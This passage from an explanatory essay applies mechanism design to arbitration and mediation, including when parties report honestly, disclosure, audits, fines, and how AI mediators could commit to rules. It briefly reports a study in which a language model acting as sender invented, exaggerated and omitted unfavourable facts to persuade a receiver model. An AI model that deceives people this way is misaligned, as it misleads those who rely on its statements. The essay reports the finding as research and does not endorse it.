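Together these give *g*(θ, θ) ≥ *g*(θ′, θ) ≥ *g*(θ′, θ′), so the award under θ is at least as high as the award under θ′. The two states are arbitrary, so the same argument with θ and θ′ exchanged gives the opposite inequality, and the two awards must be equal. A procedure that makes both parties truthful therefore has to award the same sum whatever the facts are.

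In the kitchen dispute, suppose a proper worktop would cost $1,000. The arbiter aims to award the owner that sum if the owner never agreed to laminate, and nothing otherwise. The table shows the owner's award for each pair of reports.

| | Builder reports "agreed" | Builder reports "not agreed" |
|---|---|---|
| Owner reports "agreed" | $0 | any sum |
| Owner reports "not agreed" | *x* | $1,000 |

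Whether each side has reason to be honest depends on *x*, the award when each tells the story that suits it. If the owner did not agree, an honest builder pays $1,000 and a lying one pays *x*, so the builder gains nothing by lying only if *x* is at least $1,000. If the owner did agree, an honest owner gets nothing and a lying one gets *x*, so the owner gains nothing by lying only if *x* is zero or less. No value of *x* meets both conditions. If the arbiter splits the difference at $500, the owner always denies the agreement, the builder always asserts it, and the award is always $500. If the owner bears the burden of proof, *x* is zero and the owner always loses.

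The proof doesn't depend on how intelligent the arbiter is, because the function *g* can stand for any way of reading two submissions, including a subtle judgment about which one sounds sincere. As long as a liar can write anything an honest party could, without extra effort or penalty, the parties have the same choices and the same stakes in both states. They are therefore playing the same game, and there is no reason for the outcome to differ.

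By the revelation principle, further rounds of written argument don't change this. It also doesn't help if only one party knows the facts, because that party will send whichever report gets it the best outcome.

### Which assumptions can an arbiter drop?

The proof depends on several assumptions. To get honest reports, an arbiter must find or create a dispute in which at least one of those assumptions fails.

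One assumption is that the parties' gains and losses cancel out, which isn't true if some outcomes are bad for both. Suppose the arbiter refuses to decide whenever the accounts conflict, and the quarrel that follows costs the owner $100 and the builder $1,100. If the owner never agreed to laminate, the builder does better to admit it and pay $1,000. If the owner did agree, the owner does better to admit it and get nothing than to lose $100. Each party now does better by being honest, provided that each expects the other to be honest.

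This procedure also has a bad equilibrium. If a builder always reports "agreed", an owner with a valid claim must either give in, which costs nothing, or lose $100, so the owner gives in. The arbiter then receives two matching accounts and has no sign that they are false.

The gains and losses also don't cancel if the parties have different priorities. The owner might value a return visit by the builder at $800, while the visit would cost the builder $300. Both could be better off if they revealed these figures, although each would like to shade their own. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves showed in the early 1970s how payments can remove that temptation. Under their method, the builder would return whenever the reported value exceeds the reported cost. The owner would pay the builder's reported cost, $300, and the builder would receive the owner's reported value, $800, so neither could improve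 their own price by lying.

Someone else has to supply the missing $500, and an arbitration service would be unlikely to pay it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences names this failure to balance the budget as the method's main drawback. No such method helps with the worktop, because both sides value a dollar equally and disagree only about who should have it.

The proof also assumes that the arbiter sees only what the parties write. If a plumber's report reaches the arbiter regardless of what they write, the award can depend on that report, so the parties no longer face the same game in the two states.

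Finally, the proof assumes that people lose nothing by lying. Suppose the owner dislikes lying as much as losing *a* dollars and the builder as much as losing *b*. Both will then be honest only if *x* is at most *a* and at least 1,000 − *b*, which is possible only if *a* + *b* is at least 1,000. Two people who would each give up $500 to avoid lying could therefore settle the worktop dispute honestly. So could an owner who doesn't mind lying and a builder who would give up $1,000 to avoid it, if the arbiter always believed the builder, but the arbiter would have to know which of them was which. Evidence, audits and fines work by making these last two assumptions false.

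### A go-between who adds nothing

A mediator can make use of the risk of conflict, which the proof left out. If the parties reject its proposal, they may go to court or, if they are states, to war, and both end up worse off. Much of the theory comes from the study of international conflict, but the same models apply to lawsuits.

*When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) starts with two countries that dispute something worth 1. Country 1 makes a single offer, and country 2 accepts it or fights. Suppose country 1 has a 40 percent chance of winning a war, which would cost it 0.1. War would cost country 2 either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability, and only country 2 knows which.

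Country 1 can demand 0.5, which country 2 will always accept, or 0.9, which country 2 will accept only if its losses from war would be 0.5. Demanding 0.5 gives country 1 a payoff of 0.5. Demanding 0.9 gives it 0.9 half the time and a war worth 0.3 the other half, for an average of 0.6. Country 1 therefore demands 0.9, and war breaks out half the time.

Talking first doesn't help. If country 1 believed a statement that war would do country 2 little harm, it would demand only 0.5, so country 2 would always make that statement. A mediator who meets each side in private doesn't help either. If the mediator passes on what country 2 says, country 2 has the same reason to lie. If the mediator keeps it secret, country 1 learns nothing and makes the same demand as before.

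Fey and Ramsay prove that this holds for a wide class of bargaining games. The mediator may be neutral or biased, and may talk to the parties any number of times. As long as it has no information of its own, cannot change the stakes and cannot force a settlement, the parties can reach exactly the same outcomes by talking directly to each other. The proof shows how they could imitate any mediator. Both sides announce their costs and a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to draw the recommendation that the mediator would have drawn. If at least one side picked its number at random, the other can't influence the draw. A side that departs from the recommendation ends up at war, which is never better for it than the settlement.

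Field evidence also suggests that mediators do better when they have independent information. In a 2008 study by Burcu Savun, the predicted chance that mediation would succeed was 39.7 percent when the mediator had good independent information about the parties, and 1.4 percent when it had none. But Savun used embassies, trade and alliances to measure how much a mediator knew. Those ties also give a mediator more ability to make threats and promises, which may partly explain the difference.

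### When a secret helps

In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) use a similar model but reach the opposite conclusion about mediators. In their model, the parties are uncertain about who would win, not about what fighting would cost.

In a simple example, two sides dispute a prize worth 1, and a war would reduce it to 0.7. Each side is strong or weak with equal probability and knows only its own strength. If they fight, a strong side takes the whole 0.7 from a weak one, and equally matched sides get 0.35 each. Without further information, an equal split fails because a strong side would get 0.5 from it but expects 0.525 from fighting (half of 0.7 plus half of 0.35).

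The first case is an arbiter that can enforce its award once both sides have agreed to take part. It asks each side in private whether it is strong. Sides that give the same answer split the prize equally, and a side that claims strength against a weak one gets a larger share, *b*. A weak side will then claim to be strong. To deter this, the arbiter lets the talks fail in a fraction *f* of the cases in which both sides claim strength. Two conditions have to hold.

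A weak side must not gain by lying. If honest, it gets 0.5 against a weak opponent and 1 − *b* against a strong one. If it lies, it gets *b* against a weak opponent, and against a strong one it gets 0.5 when the talks succeed and nothing when they fail. Honesty pays if

*b* ≤ 0.5 + 0.25*f*

A strong side must also prefer arbitration to war, which it expects to be worth 0.525. This requires

*b* ≥ 0.55 + 0.15*f*

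With no risk of failure, *b* would have to be at most 0.5 and at least 0.55, which is impossible. The smallest *f* that satisfies both conditions is 0.5, which makes *b* 0.625. The arbiter then gives a strong side 0.625 against a weak one and lets half of the talks between two strong sides fail. Two strong sides meet a quarter of the time, so 87.5 percent of disputes end peacefully.

A mediator can't copy this plan directly. A strong side that is offered 0.625 can work out that its opponent is weak, and will reject the offer and fight for 0.7. The mediator could always offer 0.7 instead, but then weak sides would find lying more attractive, and to deter them, four-fifths of the talks between strong sides would have to fail. This arrangement brings peace in 80 percent of disputes, which is the best the two sides can do by talking directly.

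In Hörner and colleagues' solution, the mediator sometimes hides the opponent's weakness. When a strong side faces a weak one, the mediator proposes 0.7 for the strong side and 0.3 for the weak one in five cases out of eight, and an equal split in the other three. The strong side still averages 0.625. When it is offered 0.5, it can't tell whether its opponent is weak or strong. The probability that the opponent is weak is 3/7, so fighting is worth (3/7 × 0.7) + (4/7 × 0.35) = 0.5, the same as the offer, and the strong side has no reason to refuse.

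| Procedure | Strong side's share against a weak one | Talks between two strong sides that fail | Chance of peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter that can enforce its award | 0.625 | 50% | 87.5% |
| Mediator that hears private reports | 0.7 or 0.5, averaging 0.625 | 50% | 87.5% |
| Direct talk | 0.7 | 80% | 80% |

The two models give different results because they differ in whether an opponent's secret affects the value of fighting. In Fey and Ramsay's model, learning that war would be costly for an opponent doesn't change what a country itself would get by fighting. The two sides can therefore announce their costs openly, and the mediator's discretion adds nothing. In the model of Hörner and colleagues, learning that the opponent is weak makes fighting more attractive, so the mediator's discretion matters.

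A lawsuit can involve both kinds of secret. How much the builder can afford to spend on a lawyer is a private cost, while whether the builder's neighbour overheard the conversation about the worktop affects who would win. According to the theory, a confidential mediator can do more when the secret affects who would win than when it is a private cost.

Even there, the mediator must be willing to quit. When both sides have truthfully reported that they are strong, they would accept an equal split, and a breakdown destroys 0.3 of the prize without benefiting either. A mediator that only wants a settlement will be tempted to propose the split. If the parties expect this, weak ones will claim to be strong. Hörner and colleagues argue that a mediator unable to commit to quitting may do no better than direct talk. In their model, an arbiter with enforcement powers but no such commitment does even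 worse, because the parties would not agree to enter any arbitration procedure.

### A computer mediator in the laboratory

In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) tested this theory with a computer that followed the mediator's plan exactly. The 144 participants, mostly students, played in pairs for a prize of 100 points, which shrank to 70 if they failed to agree. In half the sessions, players were strong or weak with equal probability, as in the example. In some rounds, players sent messages to each other and then made demands. In others, they reported to the computer, whose rules and probabilities stayed on the screen. In the rest, another participant acted as mediator with no fixed plan.

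The table gives the results for the sessions in which both types were equally likely.

| Procedure | Weak players who admitted weakness | Disputes settled |
|---|---|---|
| Direct talk | 31% | 57% |
| Human mediator | 38% | 50% |
| Computer mediator | 57% | 55% |
| Theory for the computer mediator | 100% | 87.5% |

The computer made weak players much more honest, as the theory predicts, but it didn't produce more settlements. The pattern was the same in the other sessions, where only a third of players were strong. Honest reports by weak players rose from 30 to 64 percent with the computer, but settlements went from 49 to 46 percent, although the theory allowed for 78 percent.

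Part of the explanation is that honesty reached only 57 percent. Every weak player who claimed to be strong made the computer more likely to receive two strong claims and refuse to mediate. Strong players who had reported truthfully also rejected more than a third of the equal splits that the computer offered them. The plan makes a strong player exactly indifferent between accepting half and fighting, so there is no margin for error. If half of the weak players lie, an offer of half more often comes from a dispute with a weak opponent, and fighting is worth about 51.3 points instead of 50, assuming the opponent would have accepted the split.

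A gain of 1.3 points gives a player little reason to fight, and Casella and colleagues found that most players' mistakes reduced their own earnings very little. Given how the others behaved, 93 percent of the strong players and 64 percent of the weak ones earned within 5 percent of the most they could have. But a choice that loses one player a point or two can still destroy 30 points of the shared prize.

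Settlements also fell far short in the sessions with fewer strong players, even though the computer's plan there did not involve hiding weakness. The shortfall in those sessions came mainly from the computer's refusals to mediate, which are supposed to keep weak players honest. It refused 228 times, but would have refused 107 times if every weak player had told the truth.

The human mediators made the opposite mistake and walked away too rarely after two claims of strength. In the sessions with equal numbers, they walked away 35 percent of the time, though the plan called for 50 percent. In the other sessions, they did so 50 percent of the time, though the plan called for always walking away. Weak players lied to the human mediators more than to the computer.

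These were inexperienced players in an abstract game, and parties advised by lawyers or language models might follow the plan more closely. Casella and colleagues also mention a 2019 experiment by Andreas Blume and others, in which only one side had private information and the mediator deliberately garbled its messages. Mediation made people more truthful and moderately raised their earnings. Across these experiments, mediation increased honesty more consistently than it improved outcomes, and better outcomes depend on a design that still works when some people lie.

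### Will the parties believe the mediator?

In these models the mediator makes proposals. Many real mediators also give warnings, such as "the builder has a good case and will go to court". That raises the question of whether the mediator itself is honest.

*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2002) argues that an impartial mediator is hard to believe. A mediator who cares only about avoiding a fight has a reason to tell each side that the other is willing to fight, whether or not this is true, because both will then lower their demands. The parties know this and discount the warning. They are more likely to believe a warning from a mediator who favours them, since that mediator would gladly have told them if the opponent were bluffing.

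Kydd illustrates this with two crises. In 1982 Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." In 1999 a Russian envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, persuaded the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic to accept NATO's terms over Kosovo. Russia sympathised with Serbia, so its warning of a ground invasion was credible. The comparison is consistent with the theory but can't prove it, because Serbia had also been under NATO bombing for months.

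Kydd's mediator has its own sources of information. Fey and Ramsay note that when a mediator must rely on the parties instead, a party has reason to deceive the mediator if the other side will believe what the mediator says. A party can safely tell the truth if nobody will believe the mediator, but then the truth has no effect.

An AI mediator whose operator advertises its settlement rate is in the position of Kydd's impartial mediator. When it tells the owner that the owner's claim is weak, the owner can reasonably wonder whether it has just told the builder the same about the builder's case. The computer in the experiment avoided this problem because it made no claims about the opponent. The players only had to trust the published rule for turning reports into proposals.

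### Learning the facts a little at a time

All these procedures deal with parties who already know their own private information. *Shuttle diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) considers parties who don't yet know how much a settlement is worth to them, and a mediator who helps them find out. For example, a litigant may have only a vague idea of what the case would bring in court until an experienced mediator goes through it with them in private.

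In the example, a seller can provide a service that is worth between 0 and 1 to a buyer and costs the seller between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The mediator fixes a price of 0.5, then works through the range from the extremes towards the middle. At each step, each party privately learns whether its own value or cost is at the lower edge, at the upper edge or in between. Either party can stop the process at any step and decide whether the deal goes ahead at the fixed price.

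Suppose the service is worth 0.8 to the buyer and would cost the seller 0.4. When the edges reach 0.2 and 0.8, the buyer learns its value, stops the process and buys. The seller knows only that its cost lies between 0.2 and 0.8, but this means the service is worth more to the buyer than it costs the seller, so the deal is efficient. Each party can do no better than to wait until it learns its value, then stop and choose what suits it. The deal therefore goes ahead exactly when it is efficient, and nobody has to cover the shortfall that the method of Clarke and Groves leaves.

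Revealing information gradually keeps the parties honest because, as Gottardi and Mezzetti explain, someone who has learned only a little has few lies to choose from. If the mediator revealed everything at once and then asked for reports, no procedure in their setting would always reach the efficient result.

The method works only under demanding conditions. The parties must know little about their own values at the start, and the method breaks down if they are fully informed. The mediator must control what they learn and when. The party that didn't stop the process has to accept the other's decision, which can leave it worse off. For example, if the service had cost the seller 0.6, the buyer would still have bought it for 0.5, at a loss to the seller.

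In the kitchen dispute, this might help with the damp under the sink, since neither side knows its cause or how a court would treat it. A mediator could release an expert's findings to both sides in stages and let either settle at a fixed sum. This would not help with the worktop, because the owner and the builder were both in the room when they discussed it, so the mediator has nothing to reveal to them.

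### What can a language model commit to?

In each procedure that improves on direct talk, the mediator must commit to its rules in advance. Under the plan of Hörner and colleagues, it must propose an equal split in exactly three cases out of eight, keep each side's report secret, and abandon half of the talks in which both sides claim to be strong.

An instruction in a language model's prompt is a weak way to make such promises. Language models change verdicts when someone rewords a question, and in the test on cryptocurrency complaints, a routine update altered one verdict in nine, so a party can't rely on one to apply an exact probability. It is better to put the rule in an ordinary program. The language model could talk to the parties and record their claims, while a few lines of published code draw the random number and choose the proposal. The computer mediator in the laboratory was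 an ordinary program with no language model.

A mediator can be programmed to end talks, but the program can't ensure that the parties lose anything when it does. The plan deters lies because failed talks lead to a fight that destroys 0.3 of the prize. If the parties can open a new session with the same service or a rival a few minutes later, they lose almost nothing when talks fail. In the worked example, this amounts to setting *f* to zero, and with no risk of failure, no share kept weak sides honest and strong sides willing. The main attraction of using AI, cheap and fast mediation, therefore weakens the threat that the theory depends on. An operator could bar the parties from returning for some months, but it would lose fees and couldn't bind its competitors.

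Secrecy is, in principle, easier to arrange. An operator can take each side's report in a separate conversation, so the model talking to the owner has not read the builder's report. The parties would still have to trust the operator, and an owner might hesitate to admit a weakness to a service that the builder's firm uses every week.

The operator also needs good estimates. The plan was calculated for a population in which half of the parties are strong. If only 45 percent are, a strong side that receives an offer of half should expect about 0.517 from fighting, so it will refuse. A cautious operator could hide weakness less often than the ideal plan does. This would settle fewer disputes in theory, but small errors and occasional lies would do less damage.

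Because a program is easy to run many times, the operator of a binding arbiter can test directly whether lying earns a party a better award. The operator could take cases in which it knows the facts, have a language model write false accounts for one side while the other side stays truthful, and record whether any of them earns a better award than the true account. If one does, the procedure is not incentive compatible. Finding none would prove little, since a cleverer party might find a lie that the model missed. No search is needed when the file contains only two people's words about a fact like the worktop agreement, because the proof already shows that either some lie earns a better award or the award doesn't depend on whether the owner agreed.

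## What changes when some claims can be proved and lies can be punished?

The proof that an honest procedure must always award the same sum assumed that the parties could prove nothing and faced no penalty for lying. Neither assumption holds for much of the kitchen dispute. Nobody can prove what the owner and the builder said about the worktop, but an inspector can examine the cupboards, and a service can fine an owner who claims $4,000 for a $2,500 repair.

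Evidence is verifiable if a party can choose whether to show it but cannot fake it or lie about what it contains, as with a bank record.

### Why silence can give a party away

Suppose an inspector grades the builder's work from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent) and gives a certificate of the grade only to the builder. The four grades are equally likely. The arbiter awards the builder $1,000 times the grade if the builder shows the certificate, or $1,000 times its best estimate of the grade if the builder says nothing.

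If every builder stayed silent, the average grade would be 2.5 and each would earn $2,500. Builders with a 3 or a 4 would then earn more by showing their certificates, so silence would come to indicate a grade below 3.

| Builders who stay silent | Correct award for silence | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| Grades 1, 2, 3 and 4 | $2,500 | Grades 3 and 4 |
| Grades 1 and 2 | $1,500 | Grade 2 |
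| Grade 1 only | $1,000 | Nobody |

Economists call this process unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. If the arbiter is sceptical of silence, every builder except the worst discloses, and the arbiter learns every grade without being able to demand a document. The last row shows the most extreme adverse inference, in which the arbiter treats a missing certificate as proof of the lowest grade.

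### When silence is harder to read

Unravelling stops early if the arbiter assumes that a silent builder is average. Silent builders then always get $2,500, so those with a 1 or a 2 keep quiet. On average, they deserve $1,500 and the owner overpays them by $1,000.

Disclosure can also be incomplete when the arbiter reasons perfectly but some builders have no certificate to show, a problem Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. Suppose there are eight builders. Four were never inspected, and the other four hold one certificate of each grade from 1 to 4. If the builders with grades 1 and 2 stay silent, they join the four without certificates, whose work averages 2.5. The average grade of the six silent builders is then about 2.17, so each earns about $2,167. The builder with a 2 would get only $2,000 by disclosing, so he hides the certificate. In this example, grade 2 builders hide whenever more than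 a third of all builders have no certificate.

The work of builders without certificates deserves $2,500 on average, but they get $2,167 because the arbiter can't distinguish them from builders with something to hide. An arbiter that assumed the worst would give them $1,000. An arbiter should therefore find out whether the document exists, for example by asking the inspector, before drawing an adverse inference.

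Titova and Zhang (2025) point out in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* that win-or-lose verdicts also weaken the argument. Suppose the arbiter pays the builder in full if the expected grade is at least 2.5, and nothing otherwise. If every builder stays silent, the expected grade is 2.5 and all get paid. A builder with a 4 gains nothing by disclosing, so the builder with a 1 stays hidden. Parties have more reason to disclose their evidence when the arbiter adjusts the sum to it.

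### Two opponents before a trusting arbiter

An opponent can sometimes make up for an arbiter's lack of suspicion. In 1986 Milgrom and John Roberts studied decision-makers who take evidence at face value and draw no conclusions from silence. They found that such a decision-maker can still reach the fully informed decision if the interested parties know the facts and can prove them, and if, for every wrong decision, at least one party prefers the right one. The decision-maker must also be able to recognise the right decision after seeing all the facts.

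The owner gains by proving the full facts if the award would otherwise be too low, and the builder gains by doing so if it would be too high. Only the correct award leaves neither side with a reason to add anything. In a dispute about money, any wrong sum hurts one side, so the condition about preferences is easy to meet.

The conditions about knowledge and proof are harder to meet. If the owner files only the highest of the four repair quotes, the builder may not know about the other three and can't produce them. *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation* (Bull and Watson, 2018) describes a more general danger that genuine evidence may mislead when the litigant's private information is strong compared with what the evidence suggests at face value. Here, the high quote is weak evidence of the repair's cost, but the owner has seen all four quotes.

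Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, ask whether the institution running the procedure can correct for selective evidence when the fact-finder does not. In their model, two opposed advocates each control a large pool of genuine evidence, and the fact-finder averages whatever they show. To adapt their main example to repair quotes, suppose one tradesperson in five quotes $900 for a job and the rest quote $400, so the true average is $500. The owner shows only the $900 quotes and the builder only the $400 ones. If the fact-finder sees equal numbers of each, their average is $650.

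Cao and Sun's solution gives every item a fixed weight before anyone knows what it contains. If a party withholds an item, its slot stays empty and its weight disappears. With 100 slots each, the owner can fill about 20 with high quotes and the builder about 80 with low ones. The average of the 100 visible quotes is $500, even though both sides selected their evidence and the fact-finder did not correct for it. If both sides could instead spread all their assigned weight over the quotes they show, the average would return to $650.

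A service that summarises each side's evidence in the same number of words might therefore introduce unintended bias, because it would give the owner's rare high quotes as much space as the builder's common low ones.

Equal slots give the right answer only if both pools come from the same population. If one side's evidence tends to deviate further in its favour, that side needs less than half the weight. The parties must also register each quote in advance, since otherwise the owner could keep asking tradespeople until enough of them said $900. Even when the average is right, it is less precise than with full disclosure. By Cao and Sun's formula, its variance in the example is 36 percent higher, about the same loss as discarding a quarter of the quotes at random.

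### Are people suspicious enough?

*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) reports experiments in which 324 people played a game much like the one with the certificate. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it, but could not lie about it. The other player guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was higher, and the second earned more when it was more accurate.

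About 95 percent of players with a 4 or a 5 revealed it, but most players with a 2 hid it. Hiding a 2 was the profitable choice because the guessers overestimated hidden numbers. They understood that players rarely revealed a 1, but they underestimated how often players revealed a 2 or a 3, so they overestimated the chance that a hidden number was a 2 or a 3.

Playing both roles for 45 rounds didn't correct this. Players came to behave as the theory predicts only when they learned the hidden number after every round. Telling them late in the game how often people had revealed each number was not enough. An arbiter is unlikely to learn this way, because it seldom finds out what a party withheld.

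Real parties also choose among many pieces of evidence. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) studied this with 414 students in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*. A computer picked a red or a yellow urn, and a sender saw its colour and the letters on some balls drawn from it. The best letter, A, was on 45 percent of the balls in the red urn and 10 percent of those in the yellow one. Depending on the version, the sender could show one ball or up to three, and had exactly that many to choose from, or 10, or 50. The receiver then estimated the probability that the urn was red, and the sender earned more when the estimate was higher.

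A single A drawn at random should raise that probability from 50 to 82 percent. But a sender with 50 balls from the yellow urn has more than a 99 percent chance of holding at least one A. If senders always show their best ball, an A chosen from 50 should leave the estimate close to 50 percent. After seeing an A, receivers gave an average estimate of 82 percent when the sender had one ball and 64 percent when the sender had 50. They understood that the sender had selected the ball, but many didn't adjust enough for it.

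Concealment and selection misled receivers by similar amounts. When a sender with no spare balls showed nothing, receivers' estimates were 10 to 15 percentage points too high, given how senders behaved. When a sender filled every slot from a larger pool, estimates were 5 to 12 points too high. But selection was much more common. Senders used only about two-thirds of their slots when they had no spare balls, but 95 to 100 percent when they had 10 or 50 balls to choose from and so seldom needed to leave a slot empty.

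Asking for more evidence helped when the evidence covered a good part of what was available. Letting the sender show three of 10 balls instead of one raised the correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's estimate from 0.26 to 0.62. With 50 balls, the same change made no significant difference. In the kitchen dispute, asking the builder for three text messages might help if there were only 10 to choose from, but would do little if there were 200.

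Some senders also passed up easy gains. In the three versions the paper describes in most detail, between 9 and 18 percent of senders showed their best balls when the urn was red but often avoided showing misleading ones when it was yellow. Farina and colleagues call these senders deception-averse. Even their silence conveys information, which limits the benefit of forcing everyone to disclose. In a simulation of the single-ball version, compulsory disclosure raised the correlation from 0.32 to at most 0.34.

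Disclosing one fact doesn't seem to make people more suspicious about another that is withheld. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders who could reveal two attributes expected receivers to become more sceptical about whatever they withheld, especially if they revealed only one, but the receivers did not.

### What models do with silence

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tests language models as senders and receivers in simulated job applications, insurance claims and used-car sales. The sender knew 12 or 24 facts, half of them checkable, and wrote the receiver a message. The receiver could pay to check a few claims before estimating all the facts. The sender was penalized if a checkable claim turned out to be false.

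To isolate the effect of checking, the researchers replayed the games with Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver. Without any checks, Grok invented and exaggerated much more. When the receiver automatically learned the truth about every fact that Grok mentioned, Grok largely stopped inventing facts but left out more unfavourable ones. The receiver was still most accurate in this version, so the checks helped it more than the omissions hurt it.

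Mahmud and colleagues also measured how far below average the receivers set their estimates of omitted facts. A sceptical receiver should have a clearly positive score. In the games with 12 facts, the five models scored between 0.03 and 0.10. In the larger games, senders left out at least half of the information, weighted by importance. Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini still scored between −0.02 and 0, which means they treated missing facts as about average.

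That isn't necessarily a mistake. Each claim slightly reduced the sender's payoff, so senders sometimes had an innocent reason to leave out a favorable fact. Leaving facts out also didn't always help the sender. Gemini left out the most as a sender and earned the least, though its messages were also by far the least convincing. A cleaner test would give models the number game of Jin and colleagues, in which disclosure doesn't reduce the sender's payoff and the sender always has something to disclose.

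Models seem better at weighing evidence they can see. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) showed models evidence in stages, using historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The larger models' beliefs about guilt roughly followed the rules of probability. But every model eventually saw all the evidence, so the experiment didn't test whether models would notice if the prosecution withheld something.

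Instead of relying on the model to infer that something is missing, an operator could require the owner to answer a direct question on the filing form, such as "Did you obtain any other quotes?" An owner hiding three quotes would then have to disclose them or make a false statement, which the service could punish if it later found the quotes.

### How often must someone check?

Suppose the owner claims $4,000 for a repair that costs $2,500. With probability *p*, the service sends an independent assessor who finds the true cost. The owner then receives $2,500 and pays a fine *F*. Otherwise the owner receives the full $4,000. Compared with an honest claim, the expected gain from exaggerating is

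(1 − *p*) × 1,500 − *p* × *F*

The exaggeration doesn't pay if this is zero or less, which requires

*p* ≥ 1,500 / (1,500 + *F*)

The last column of the table gives the average cost to an honest owner if one audit in ten wrongly finds an exaggeration.

| Fine | Minimum audit probability | Average cost to an honest owner |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100% | $0 |
| $1,500 | 50% | $75 |
| $4,500 | 25% | $113 |
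| $13,500 | 10% | $135 |

Without a fine, the service has to check every claim, because an owner caught lying ends up no worse off than if they had told the truth. Higher fines let the service check fewer claims. If an assessor's visit costs $200, checking a quarter of claims costs an average of $50 per case. But higher fines also concentrate the cost of assessors' mistakes on a few honest owners. In the third row, honest owners lose $113 on average, but each one wrongly accused loses $4,500.

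A fixed fine deters small exaggerations better than large ones. With a $1,500 fine and a 50 percent chance of an audit, exaggerating by $3,000 still gains $750 on average. If the fine is instead *k* times the exaggeration, the minimum audit probability needed to deter a lie is 1/(1 + *k*), whatever the lie's size. If *k* is 3, the minimum is 25 percent.

The service must also commit to its audits and keep them unpredictable. If the audits deter everyone, the assessors will find nothing, and the operator will be tempted to drop the audits to save money. An owner who can predict which claims will escape an audit will exaggerate only those.

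### Honest mistakes and empty pockets

Imperfect audits deter less. Suppose an assessor catches a share *d* of exaggerations and wrongly accuses a share *e* of honest owners, who still receive their $2,500 but pay the fine. The minimum audit probability becomes

*p* ≥ 1,500 / [*d*(1,500 + *F*) − *eF*]

With a fine of $4,500, an assessor who catches 80 percent of exaggerations and wrongly accuses 10 percent of honest owners has to check about 34 percent of claims instead of 25 percent. False accusations weaken deterrence because honest owners can be fined too.

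Some owners claim too much without being dishonest, such as one who claims $4,000 because the only tradesperson they asked quoted that price. Two careful assessors may also disagree about the same repair. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) argues that two language-model evaluations can likewise differ by chance, so a scheme that punishes divergence needs repeated comparisons or other evidence of manipulation. A service could ignore differences below $500, but then every owner could add nearly $500 without risking a fine. It might do better to fine owners for concealing quotes than for being wrong about the cost, because they can control only what they disclose.

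Fines also fail against people who can't pay them. Suppose the service audits a quarter of claims and threatens a $4,500 fine, but the owner can pay only $500. On average, exaggerating then gains the owner $1,125 from unaudited claims and costs $125 in fines, a net gain of $1,000. The service would have to audit 75 percent of such owners' claims to remove that gain.

One option is to require a deposit, but that would exclude some people with good claims. Another is to cancel the award of anyone caught lying. The owner in the example would lose a valid $2,500 claim, which has the same effect as a $2,500 fine and lowers the minimum audit probability to 37.5 percent. This works even if the owner has no savings. But it doesn't deter someone who invents the whole claim, because they have no valid award to lose, and it is very harsh on an honest owner whom the assessor wrongly accuses.

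None of this helps with the worktop, because an assessor can't inspect a conversation. Stricter audits of repair costs might even encourage an owner to slant uncheckable claims like this one instead.

### Choosing what to check

A service doesn't have to check for every possible lie. Ceppi, Kash and Frongillo (2019), in *Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money*, call a false report harmless if it could never benefit the person who makes it. The kitchen owner has no reason to claim less than $2,500, so the service doesn't need to check for that lie.

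Ceppi and colleagues describe an earlier example in which companies bid for licences to sell goods in certain cities. If the government can check that a winner has enough stock, no company can exaggerate how much the licences are worth to it. When each company wants only one particular set of cities, this check can replace payments in any allocation rule that payments would have made truthful. The check is not enough if a company would accept two or more sets.

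In 1986, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont studied a stranger consequence of partial checking. They assumed that the lies a person can get away with depend on the truth. Suppose damage to a cabinet is minor, moderate or severe, and the owner can use photographs to pass it off as one level worse but not two. The arbiter wants to award a new cabinet for moderate or severe damage and a repair for minor damage.

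If the arbiter awards a new cabinet to everyone who reports moderate damage, owners with minor damage will report moderate damage. The arbiter can instead award a new cabinet only to owners who report severe damage. Owners with minor damage can't pass it off as severe, so they get a repair. Owners with moderate damage exaggerate by one level and get the new cabinet they deserve. Every owner who acts in their own interest gets the right award, although some lie.

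No truthful procedure can achieve this. The revelation principle, that a truthful procedure can match any other, can therefore fail when the lies a party can tell depend on the facts. In practice, though, rewarding exaggeration penalises anyone who is scrupulous or doesn't know how the system works, because an owner with moderate damage who tells the truth gets only a repair.

Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein studied what a listener should check when it can't check everything. Suppose the owner deserves a full refund only if at least two of three complaints are true, and the arbiter can investigate only one. Each complaint is equally likely to be true or false, independently of the others. The table compares three ways of choosing which complaint to investigate.

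| Who chooses the complaint to investigate | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|
| The owner | 37.5% |
| The arbiter, at random from all three | 25% |
| The owner names two, and the arbiter picks one of them at random | 18.75% |

In each case the arbiter grants the refund if the complaint it checks proves true. An owner with one true complaint always wins under the first method. Under the third, that owner must also name a false complaint, and the arbiter checks the false one half the time. An owner with two true complaints always wins. The owner's claims are therefore useful even though the arbiter doesn't trust them, because the arbiter can use them to decide what to check.

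The arbiter also has no reason to abandon the third method halfway through. If the complaint it investigates is true, there is a 73 percent chance that the owner deserves the refund. If it is false, the owner can't have had two true complaints to name. Titova and Zhang report that Glazer and Rubinstein found more generally that the listener doesn't need to commit in advance when what the speaker wants doesn't depend on the facts. Routine audits lack this advantage, because an operator has a reason to cut them once they succeed.

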